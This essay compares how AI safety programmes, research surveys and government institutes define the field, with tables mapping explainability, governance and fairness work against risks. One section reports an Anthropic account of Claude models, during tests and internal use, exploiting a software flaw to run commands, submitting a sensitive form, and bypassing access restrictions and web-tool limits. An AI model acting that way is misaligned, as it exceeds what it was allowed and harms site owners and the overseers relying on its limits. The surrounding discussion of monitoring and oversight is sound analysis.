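2. For each activity, ask whether it could detect each risk, reduce it, do both or do neither, and write down the reason. An activity detects a risk if it gives people evidence they would otherwise lack. It reduces a risk if it makes the harm less likely or less severe.
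3. Read along the rows. An empty row is a gap. If a row has detection but no reduction, staff may find a problem they can't fix. If it has reduction but no detection, they may not know how serious the problem is or whether the fix worked.

The written reasons help prevent overly generous marking. A governance framework can mention every risk, so it should get a mark only where someone can name a decision it might change. A mark means only that an activity could help. An empty row can be reasonable, since a course on biological weapons doesn't have to cover job losses. But "AI safety" is then a misleading title for the course.

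A good list to start from is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce. It has eight risks in three groups:

- Malicious use: scams, fake intimate images and other criminal uses of AI-generated content; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions: unreliability and loss of control.
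- Systemic risks: effects on the labour market, and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves. "Systemic" here refers to the effects of widespread use, which is not what it means in the EU's AI Act.

The 2026 edition of the report doesn't list bias. It focuses on "emerging risks", which it defines as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had a section on bias among the malfunctions, between unreliability and loss of control, and other sections on privacy, the environment and copyright. Before that, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) included biased outputs among the harms AI was already causing. The 2026 edition acknowledges in a footnote that its scope is narrower.

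According to the 2026 foreword, the writers narrowed the scope because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and because other bodies, including a UN scientific panel, were looking at the broader effects. The panel's preliminary report, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates to 1 July 2026, may be a better place to look for those effects. These reasons don't show that bias is no longer a safety problem, as a funder might conclude from the change. Anyone who uses the 2026 list to check a whole programme would therefore need to add the missing risks.

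Both editions also cover only general-purpose AI, so they leave out systems like a bank's loan model or a hospital's tumour detector. In the tables below, errors by such models count as unreliability. The tables also add three rows to the eight risks, for discrimination, loss of privacy, and wrong decisions that nobody can overturn.

### Explainability, governance and fairness alone

A hypothetical company trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. In its AI safety programme, staff explain the model's outputs by crediting parts of the input and using counterfactuals, follow a governance framework like NIST's, and use a fairness toolkit. The verdicts here are judgements, and some would change if the company did the work differently.

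| Risk | Explaining outputs | Governance framework | Fairness toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fake intimate images | Neither: the reasons for an output don't show how someone will use it | Detect: victims can complain to a named office | Neither: a scam can hurt every group equally |
| Manipulation | Neither: input credits don't show whether readers changed their minds | Reduce: managers can forbid customers to use the model for covert persuasion | Neither: it compares decisions about people, not changes in their beliefs |
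| Cyberattacks | Neither: it doesn't test what the model could break into | Reduce: staff can suspend customers who launch attacks | Neither: a fair model can still write malicious code |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Neither: it explains ordinary answers, not what the model knows about pathogens | Reduce: staff can vet customers, though no test tells them how much the model could help | Neither: a fair model can still know how to make a weapon |
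| Unreliability | Detect: an explanation may expose a bad rule, such as using snow to recognise wolves | Both: staff test the model before approval and can withdraw it | Detect: it finds errors that fall mainly on one group, but not those that everyone suffers |
| Loss of control | Neither: input credits don't reveal a hidden goal | Reduce: staff can plan a shutdown, which helps if the model doesn't evade it | Neither: a model can treat every group alike and still deceive its operators |
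| Job losses | Neither: knowing why a model gave an answer doesn't save anyone's job | Neither: the company doesn't decide whom its customers employ | Neither: it can compare who gets hired, but not how many jobs remain |
| Weaker human judgement | Depends: reasons can help people question an answer or persuade them to accept it | Reduce: a rule can make doctors reach a diagnosis before they see the model's | Neither: it examines the model's decisions, not how people respond |
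| Discrimination | Detect: it may show that the model relies on a stand-in for ethnicity | Reduce: managers can refuse to release a biased model | Both: it measures gaps between groups and can narrow them |
| Loss of privacy | Neither: it isn't designed to find personal details the model has memorised | Reduce: rules can limit which data staff collect | Neither: it needs data on people's sex or ethnicity, which may add to the risk |
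| Wrong decisions that stand | Reduce: a counterfactual can help someone contest a refusal | Reduce: an appeals office can correct mistakes | Detect: it can count wrongful refusals but can't reopen any |

The programme covers discrimination, unreliability and wrong decisions well. Job losses is the only row with no marks, but coverage is also thin in six other rows, where only the governance framework has a mark. In five of those, the framework could reduce the risk but not detect it. For example, managers could vet customers to prevent a biological attack, but they would be guessing how dangerous their model was.

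### The missing work

Tests for dangerous capabilities would give those managers some evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues mention a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A company that has never run a test like this can't tell whether its own model could help a criminal find vulnerabilities.

The programme also has no alignment training, so nothing in it makes the model less likely to deceive its users or ignore an instruction to stop.

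Staff will also need ways to oversee systems more capable than themselves. If a model writes code that no employee can follow, a manager who approves it hasn't really checked it. Research on "scalable oversight" looks for solutions, for instance by having two strong models argue in front of a weaker judge, or using a weaker but trusted model to monitor a stronger one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) supports this research but warns that it could also help developers build systems that people can't reliably monitor.

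Robustness to attack is missing as well. The same document cites a competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. A company may have a firm rule against helping with weapons even though anyone can get its model to provide that help.

The security of the model's weights matters even to someone who mainly trusts governance. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other computers, where the company can't vet customers, suspend anyone or switch the model off. One theft could therefore undo most of the protection governance provides against misuse.

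A list of risks can hide gaps of this kind, because one risk may need several sorts of work but a single mark makes it look covered. A list of research areas is a useful second check. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) consulted more than 100 participants from 11 countries for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which sorts technical safety research into three areas: assessing a system's risks, developing it so that it behaves as intended, and controlling it once it is in use.

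The document has 13 main headings, and the imaginary programme fits under five of them if we count generously. A bias audit counts as an audit, and a study of who gets loans counts as an impact assessment. The governance framework fits under "system safety", which includes how an organisation responds to bad news about its model, and a review of whether the framework works fits under monitoring of the wider AI industry. Explainability appears under verification, where Song and colleagues call current tools "often unreliable". Fairness between groups has no entry, though inequality is on a list of topics for field tests.

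The programme has nothing under dangerous capabilities, loss of control, or the design and training of safer models. This confirms most of the gaps, but weight security would be easy to miss because the document has only a few brief mentions of model theft. The check is also somewhat unfair to governance, since Song and colleagues deliberately left out policy research.

The company would do slightly worse under the July 2026 update, even if it had changed nothing. Bengio and colleagues no longer list explainability separately, and they consider it unclear how much practical value mechanistic interpretability adds. They also made societal resilience a fourth area, which covers work such as reporting incidents and recovering from attacks, so a company with a good complaints office could claim a little credit there.

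### A programme about catastrophe alone

Suppose a rival company counts only work on catastrophic risk as AI safety. Its staff test for dangerous capabilities, use alignment training and oversight to keep the model under control, and protect the model and its weights from attack.

| Risk | Dangerous-capability tests | Alignment and oversight | Robustness and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fake intimate images | Neither: testers look for much larger harms | Reduce: a model that refuses to help with weapons may also learn to refuse fraud | Reduce: the same defences make those refusals harder to bypass |
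| Manipulation | Detect: testers can measure how well the model persuades people | Reduce: training can discourage deception | Neither: a model can mislead people without any attacker |
| Cyberattacks | Detect: testers ask the model to break into practice systems | Reduce: training can teach it to refuse real attacks | Reduce: attackers find it harder to trick or steal the model |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Detect: testers can compare people who have the model's help with people who don't | Reduce: training can teach it to refuse | Reduce: filters and secure weights keep the knowledge from attackers |
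| Unreliability | Neither: an invented drug dose isn't a dangerous capability | Reduce: training can make the model more honest about what it doesn't know | Detect: unusual inputs expose some failures, but not ordinary mistakes |
| Loss of control | Detect: testers look for skills such as evading oversight | Both: monitors may catch a bad plan, and training makes one less likely | Reduce: containment limits what the model can reach |
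| Job losses | Neither: a harmless skill can replace a worker | Neither: so can an obedient model | Neither: so can a secure one |
| Weaker human judgement | Neither: the danger is in how people use the model | Neither: people can rely too much on a model that does just what they ask | Neither: no attacker is involved |
| Discrimination | Neither: it takes no special skill to reject applicants unfairly | Neither: the company trains against catastrophe, not unequal treatment | Neither: a biased model needs no attacker |
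| Loss of privacy | Neither: testers don't check what the company collects | Reduce: training can teach the model not to reveal personal details | Reduce: security keeps thieves out, but doesn't stop the company misusing data |
| Wrong decisions that stand | Neither: the tests don't cover individual decisions | Neither: overseers watch the model, and nobody hears appeals | Neither: security doesn't correct mistakes |

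The upper half of this table has many more marks than the upper half of the other company's, but discrimination, job losses, weaker judgement and recourse have none. Unreliability and privacy have some marks, but only as side effects of work with another purpose. If a customer's chatbot kept inventing refund policies, probably nobody at this company would have the job of fixing it.

The 2026 safety report has a narrower scope but still includes labour, unreliability and human autonomy, so the company can't use that scope to defend its programme. The July 2026 Singapore document also covers more than catastrophe. It treats child safety and mental health as separate policy areas, and cites a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year, a harm that a programme looking only for mass death would do little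 to address.

The row for job losses is empty in both tables, so the companies would still have that gap if they merged. Bengio and colleagues report that early evidence shows no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as writing. Testing models won't settle how far this will go. A programme that takes the risk seriously needs labour economists, or it should say openly that it leaves the subject to others.

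### Two failures and what could have caught them

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions its Claude models took on real systems during tests and everyday work inside the company. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier that year.

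A fairness toolkit could not have caught any of this, because no group of people was getting worse decisions than another. Input attribution might have shown which words in the instructions influenced Claude, but only after somebody had noticed a problem. A monitor that read Claude's actions as it worked would have been much more likely to catch the problem, and so would a test of how Claude responds when a website blocks it. Alignment training could have made Claude more likely to stop and ask.

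Governance could also have helped. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. If a rule had required this from the start, the form could not have gone out during a test, however badly the model behaved. The rule would not have prevented the cases that came from ordinary internal use. Anthropic withheld many details to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders can't work out which safeguard would have stopped each action.

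The other case is the American health-care software that recommended too few Black patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues investigated in a 2019 paper in *Science*, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The software gave each patient a risk score by predicting how much their care would cost. A hospital treated the score as a measure of how ill the patient was, and automatically put those with the highest scores forward for a programme of additional help. Less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so Black patients' scores were too low, even though the software didn't use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

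A careless audit with a fairness toolkit would have passed the software. If the auditor had used costs as the real outcome, the predictions would have looked about equally accurate for both groups. Selection rates would have looked reassuring too, because Black patients were about 12% of the people studied but a larger share of those selected. The researchers found the bias by counting chronic illnesses in patients from both groups who had the same score.

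*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first International AI Safety Report, argues that reliability is related to safety but isn't the same thing. The hospital's software, for example, predicted costs reliably but still harmed patients. Explanations of individual scores would probably not have revealed the problem, because past costs and diagnoses are sensible predictors of future costs. A governance framework could have revealed it if someone at the mapping stage had asked what the score measured and what the hospital wanted it for.

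Tests for biological weapons or hidden goals would have missed the problem, and staff on a catastrophe programme would have had no reason to examine this software. But they would have recognised the type of mistake. In the terms of Amodei and colleagues' 2016 paper, the designers had given the system the wrong objective. Song and colleagues call the relevant check "validation" and summarise it as "did I build the right system?" The fairness auditor needed to ask that question before choosing a metric.

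## How surveys of research sort and count the work

A count of the same conference papers can put safety at 2.8% or 6.3% of AI research, depending on whether it includes ethics. Such figures depend heavily on the rule for sorting papers, which usually determines in advance whether explainability, governance and fairness count as safety. Funders and officials often quote the figures as if the field had known boundaries.

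### Searching for "safe", "robust" and "align"

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large indexes of academic papers, Web of Science and Scopus, on 1 November 2023. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with some stage of a system's life. The last condition probably excluded very few papers, because the accepted words included "model", "system" and "data".

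The search found 2,666 papers, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential ones. They kept 383, about one in seven. They dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, that didn't give the need for safe AI as a motive, or that applied only to one narrow domain. Then they sorted the rest by the risk each paper addressed. From most to least common, the risks were:

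1. Noise and outliers: a model fails on corrupted or unusual data.
2. Lack of monitoring: people can't tell what a system is doing or why.
3. System misspecification: designers misunderstand what the system is for, or build it badly.
4. Lack of control enforcement: the system pursues goals that people didn't intend.
5. Unsafe exploration: a learning agent tries something dangerous.
6. Adversarial attacks: someone deliberately misleads the model.
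7. Non-stationary distributions: the world changes after training.
8. Undesirable behaviour: this group includes the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

The review places explainability under "lack of monitoring", its second-largest group. It has no group for fairness, which is surprising because it argues for a broad conception of the field.

The search terms partly determined the answer. "Robust" is an everyday word in statistics for methods that cope with bad data, so a search for it was likely to find many papers on noise and outliers. None of the search terms covered fairness, bias, explanation or governance. A study of bias in loan models would have appeared only if its abstract also used one of the three safety words, and even then the rule against narrow domains might have removed it, so the review isn't evidence that safety researchers ignore fairness.

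The choice of sources skews the result in a similar direction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and most papers that had not been peer reviewed. Much work on loss of control first appears in these sources. Their cut-off also came less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so they missed most of the research on language models that followed. Their main finding still holds, because hundreds of papers on practical problems do give safety as their motive, but the survey's proportions are much less reliable.

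### Sorting 102,329 conference papers

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, starts from a much larger pool, all 102,329 papers that 12 conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Nine are general conferences on machine learning and language technology. The other three are FAccT, AIES (on AI ethics and society) and SaTML (on secure and trustworthy machine learning).

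Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and nearly 12,000 papers matched at least one. Some keywords, such as "testing" and "validation" on the safety list, might appear in almost any machine-learning paper. When they tested the lists on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the false-positive rate was 41% for the safety list and 56% for the ethics list. They therefore had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each title and abstract and reject papers whose main topic was something else, which left 6,442 papers.

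A paper that matched only safety keywords was then classed as a safety paper, one that matched only ethics keywords as an ethics paper, and any other as mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Dividing by the whole pool gives three defensible estimates of how much AI research is about safety.

| What counts as safety | Papers | Share of 102,329 |
|---|---|---|
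| Papers with safety keywords only | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Those plus mixed papers | 3,483 | 3.4% |
| Those plus ethics papers | 6,442 | 6.3% |

Even the strictest row covers much more than catastrophic risk. The safety keywords include "existential risk" and "self-replication", but also "distributional shift", "jailbreaking" and "explainability". A paper on heat maps for chest scans would count as pure safety if its abstract mentioned explainability and nothing from the ethics list. The 2.8% figure therefore overstates the share of research on preventing catastrophe, probably by a lot. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are ethics keywords, along with the terms for bias and fairness, so a paper about frontier safety frameworks could count as mixed, or even pure ethics, depending on the wording of its abstract.

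The choice of conferences also affects the results. AIES and FAccT supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, and the pool includes no conference devoted to catastrophic risk. Without the three specialist conferences, the broadest share falls from 6.3% to 4.9%.

The language model's filtering seems fairly sound. Two people checked 120 of its decisions and agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but 111 out of 120 is simply 92.5% agreement. Kappa also subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

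$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The model kept a little over half of the papers it read. If the two checkers each kept a similar share, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be roughly 0.85, which is still high.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller used the papers to map collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of them. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp, as were 73.5% of those involving a safety author and 68.2% of those involving an ethics author.

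The overall figure is higher than the figure for either camp because a collaboration between the camps counts once in the overall figure but lowers both camps' figures. Out of every 1,000 collaborations, about 469 join two safety authors, 362 join two ethics authors and 169 cross between the camps. About 831 therefore stay within one camp, compared with only about half if the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp.

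The divide between the camps may be less rigid than 83.1% suggests. Of the authors with at least two papers, 2,328 (51%) had work that matched keywords from both lists, which makes them mixed under the survey's own rule. The three percentages add up only if the calculation left these people out or assigned each of them to a camp. In either case, the 83.1% figure doesn't show them as mixed, although they are the largest group among authors with at least two papers.

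Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two groups, and 58.0% of those chains ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics. A few prolific authors connect the whole network, so they would appear to link any two groups it was divided into.

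Another of their results suggests that the ethics field is scattered rather than tightly connected, because ethics researchers were harder to link to one another than to safety researchers. A chain of five links or fewer connected 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, compared with 16.9% of pairs with one author from each camp and 23.6% of pairs of safety authors.

### Whether the papers discuss each other

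The 2026 version of *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* examines the content of papers. Studying co-authorship alone can miss researchers who read each other's work closely but never write together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered 3,555 papers up to 9 July 2025. The ethics half consists of the 1,775 papers that AIES and FAccT had published since 2018. The safety half has 1,780 papers and extends the collection from *AI Safety for Everyone* with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, which fills one of the earlier review's gaps. The halves are nearly equal because of how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected them, so they don't show the relative size of the fields.

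A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, read the papers and gave each one two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions. Integration measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gives four modes, one for each combination of high and low scores. The counts leave out 19 papers whose full text they couldn't get.

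| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 |
| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 | Critical bridging: 59 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a paper could be classified this way just for never mentioning the other field. A study of bias in a model trained with alignment methods would normally count as disengaged too, because GPT-6 Luna had instructions not to treat overlapping topics as engagement. Not mentioning a related field is probably common in other disciplines, since I doubt that many papers on heart surgery discuss the priorities of epidemiologists.

 

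About 40% of the safety papers and 25% of the ethics papers refer to the other field at all, mostly in passing.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and compared their scores with GPT-6 Luna's. Agreement was modest at first, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons where they disagreed and changed their own scores when the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures partly measure how persuasive the model's reasons were, so the earlier ones are a better test of whether it scores papers as a person would.

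Only 100 of those 272 papers were a random sample from the disengaged group. Suppose the model had misclassified 2% of that group, about 67 papers, that belonged under critical bridging. Correcting the error would more than double the number of bridging papers, yet a sample of 100 would contain only about two of the misclassified papers. An error rate this small would not change the finding that most papers do not engage with the other field, but it could substantially change the small counts in the other three modes.

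### What the papers show about each kind of work

Researchers in both halves of the collection study explainability, but for different purposes. Ethics researchers ask whether people facing an automated decision get an explanation and whether they can act on it. Safety researchers more often look inside a model to monitor or control it. Their tools overlap more than their aims, since both groups use saliency maps and counterfactual explanations.

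Governance is similar. Papers in both fields raise concerns about weak international coordination, but ethics papers mostly treat governance as a way to decide who is liable and hold them to account, while safety papers are more concerned with keeping a system reliable throughout its life. For example, when a company releases a model's weights for anyone to download, ethics papers tend to focus on who is accountable for the model, and safety papers on who might misuse it. Among the papers that bridged the fields, 13 of the 38 from the safety side discussed public oversight, such as auditing and incident reporting, compared with only 1 of the 21 from the ethics side.

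Fairness appears mostly in the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used 116 detailed risk labels, and "bias in automated decision-making" was by far the most common, with 843 uses. Words connected with injustice, racial disparity and recourse hardly appeared in the safety half. This is partly a result of the sorting rule, which counted a fairness paper at FAccT as an ethics paper regardless of its content, while the safety half began with a search for "safe", "robust" and "align".

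Between 42% and 50% of papers that engaged with the other field or integrated its concerns, depending on the mode, raised discrimination and related harms as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But only 18% to 25% offered methods for fairness, compared with 30% of disengaged papers, and only 3% to 10% offered methods for transparency and explanation, compared with 19%. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own after correction for the number of tests. Still, they all suggest that the fields connect through arguments about values and rules, and seldom through shared tools. A funder who wants to support a fairness toolkit that also serves safety researchers would find few examples to copy.

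### Narrower and broader rules

A 2026 forum post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, applies a stricter rule. For the post, a language model sorted all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 onwards into four classes: safety, meaning frontier AI and misalignment; truthfulness and reliability, which included explainable AI; ethics, which included fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total. Its share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come.

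Interpretability was the largest safety subject, with 657 papers, even though explainable AI was not classed as safety. The same method could be counted as safety or not, depending on whether a researcher described it as "interpreting a language model" or "explaining a prediction". Policy and governance had only 26 papers, but people who write about policy rarely submit to these conferences.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown's CSET, deliberately uses a broad definition of safety research in *How we define AI safety tools*: research that helps AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects". Work on explainability, unwanted bias and governance interventions counts. Arguments about what fairness ought to mean do not. Public policy research usually doesn't either, because it tries to change other people's incentives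 and doesn't deal directly with how to build or deploy a safer system.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of AI research. This share is smaller than the forum post's, even though ETO uses a broader rule, because ETO compares safety with a much larger pool of research. Its pool is all AI research with an English title and abstract, which its figures imply is around two million articles, while the forum post covers three selective conferences and more recent years. The two percentages are therefore not comparable. ETO's data now covers 2019–2024, and its Research Almanac lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000.

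| Survey | Explainability | Governance | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, *AI Safety for Everyone* | In, under lack of monitoring | In if the paper also uses a safety word | No group of its own |
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety keyword | Ethics keyword | Ethics keyword |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, *Bridging the Gap* | In both halves | In both halves | Mostly in the ethics half |
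| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Interpretability in, explainable AI out | In, but rare | Out |
| ETO | In | Practical interventions in, public policy mostly out | Reducing bias in, debating what fairness means out |

### Counting people

Estimates of how many people work on AI safety have the same problem. In September 2025, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that there were about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. McAleese listed organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn and publications, and made "an intuitive guess" for each. At the growth rates in the analysis, the total would have reached nearly 1,400 by September 2026.

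McAleese's count includes about 120 technical staff at organisations classed under interpretability and about 223 non-technical staff at organisations classed under governance. It has no category for fairness, but it includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which do a good deal of work on present social harms, so some fairness researchers are probably counted under another heading.

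Readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether it overcounts or undercounts the field. One, who works at a Cambridge research centre listed with 25 staff, thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of very advanced AI. Another pointed out that the method misses academics who work on safety outside safety organisations.

The second problem looks bigger. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text could be retrieved, only 150 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the forum post's list. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who had matched only safety keywords, 16 times McAleese's technical total. Only 1,233 of them had written more than one of the papers, so most aren't safety specialists in any ordinary sense. The author count is the better guide to how many people have contributed to the field,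 but McAleese's figure is better for estimating how many have jobs in it.

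## How governments, companies and funders draw the line

A badly drawn boundary around AI safety makes a survey's percentage misleading, but in government it may leave nobody to study a serious harm. Governments, companies and funders have all published statements of what they count as AI safety, and several have changed what they include since 2023.

### What governments promised in November 2023

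Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed up to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They affirmed that AI should be safe "in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", which fits Tasioulas's complaint that they were stretching the word. But two paragraphs later they listed safety as one concern among many, beside explainability, fairness, accountability and bias mitigation, and called all of these "critically important". The agenda at the end deals only with the "particular safety risks" of the most capable models. The signatories therefore made no plan for the problems a fairness toolkit addresses, although they had said these were urgent.

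The day before she joined the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a much clearer definition. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said that defining AI safety meant addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. She described an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether these harms weren't "existential" for the people involved. Her definition is very close to the harm-based one and supports Alondra Nelson's point about official American usage, although the examples Nelson gave Albergotti, such as fraud against older people, aren't in the speech.

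Nelson also said that Britain had tried to narrow the term, and here the founding documents of the British AI Safety Institute only half agree. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for early testing:

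- capabilities that could help criminals or terrorists;
- effects on society, including biased outputs, loss of privacy and systemic discrimination;
- the strength of a system's safeguards;
- loss of control.

It also mentioned techniques for finding bias in training data as a tool the institute might build.

So the institute began by considering a broad range of harms, but focused on the most advanced AI systems. Its staff could have tested whether a leading language model gave women worse career advice than men. They would have had no obvious reason to examine a bank's loan model, however badly it discriminated, unless the bank had built it on a leading model.

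### Britain drops bias and keeps loss of control

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But in the same release Kyle promised that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

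These statements are hard to reconcile with the 2023 documents, which named bias repeatedly. They could all be true if the institute had never done much work on bias, in which case the government was dropping a stated commitment rather than existing work. That would be another case where the stated definition is broader than the one people apply. Critics were not reassured. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had earlier asked governments for a broad definition of AI safety.

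Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department would address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports solutions to bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance. Assurance here means ways to check that organisations adopt AI responsibly. A British company with a fairness toolkit could still apply for government funding, but much less was available. The government offered up to £400,000 when it launched the challenge in October 2023, while the AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than £15 million for grants. The comparison is rough because the assurance work has its own funding.

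Kyle's letter also shows that "security" has an unusual meaning here. Safety specialists such as Habli use the word for protection against people who intend harm, but Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". The institute still studies alignment, control and whether models can copy themselves without permission. It calls itself the world's largest government team for AI "safety and security" research.

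The new scope excludes discrimination but still covers other social harms, including some that aren't catastrophic. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six risk areas: cyber misuse, science that could help make weapons, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Criminal misuse includes fraud, which rarely causes deaths. The institute set up its societal resilience team partly because chatbots had influenced young people towards self-harm and AI tools were undermining learning in schools.

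It's hard to find a principle behind this. The institute says it prioritises severe and widespread harm, threats to national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes worse, and solutions that a government body is best placed to deliver. Discrimination by a model that thousands of employers use could be severe and widespread. The third criterion might exclude it, and the EU code's drafters used similar reasoning, but an old chatbot can encourage self-harm too. Kyle's reason, that other officials already handle bias, is a sensible way to divide work within a department, but it doesn't show that bias isn't a safety problem. A private funder who copied the institute's list would have no other department to pass the work to.

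Governance work fared better than fairness work after the change. The institute wants to turn its findings into standards and protocols that developers and governments will follow, so it still values proposals for frontier safety frameworks.

### The United States drops "safety" too

When the US AI Safety Institute opened, any of the three kinds of work could qualify an organisation to join its consortium. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) invited companies, universities and nonprofits to contribute expertise in at least one of 17 areas, including AI governance, AI fairness, and AI explainability and interpretability. "AI Safety" was another of the 17, so the notice used "safety" both for the whole enterprise and for one speciality within it.

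In March 2025 *WIRED* reported that NIST had sent the consortium's members a new agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from members, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". The earlier agreement had encouraged work on finding and correcting discrimination by gender, race, age or wealth. An organisation that had joined to work on fairness could remain a member, but the new agreement no longer included the line that justified its membership.

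Three months later, the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the department instructed the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement doesn't mention discrimination or loss of control, although the department also instructed the centre to look for hidden malicious behaviour in AI systems from rival countries.

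"Demonstrable" is an odd criterion for excluding fairness. Anyone with a list of applicants and a spreadsheet can demonstrate that a hiring tool picks men more often than women. It is far harder to demonstrate that a model has a hidden goal, as the audits of deliberately planted goals showed. If the centre applied the word literally, it would have more reason to do bias audits than most research on deception. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted the institute to survive, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That is a fair description of the weapons and hacking tests, but much less so of the broad mission Harris had announced.

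The administration didn't object to all bias tests. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order that stops federal agencies from buying chatbots that display partisan bias, which the order links to diversity, equity and inclusion (Michigan Public, 2025). Trump promised to deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". A toolkit that compares how a model treats Republicans and Democrats would fit what the government was asking for, but one that compares how it treats Black and white applicants would not, even though the statistics would be much the same. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* criticises the policy as a kind of censorship from above.

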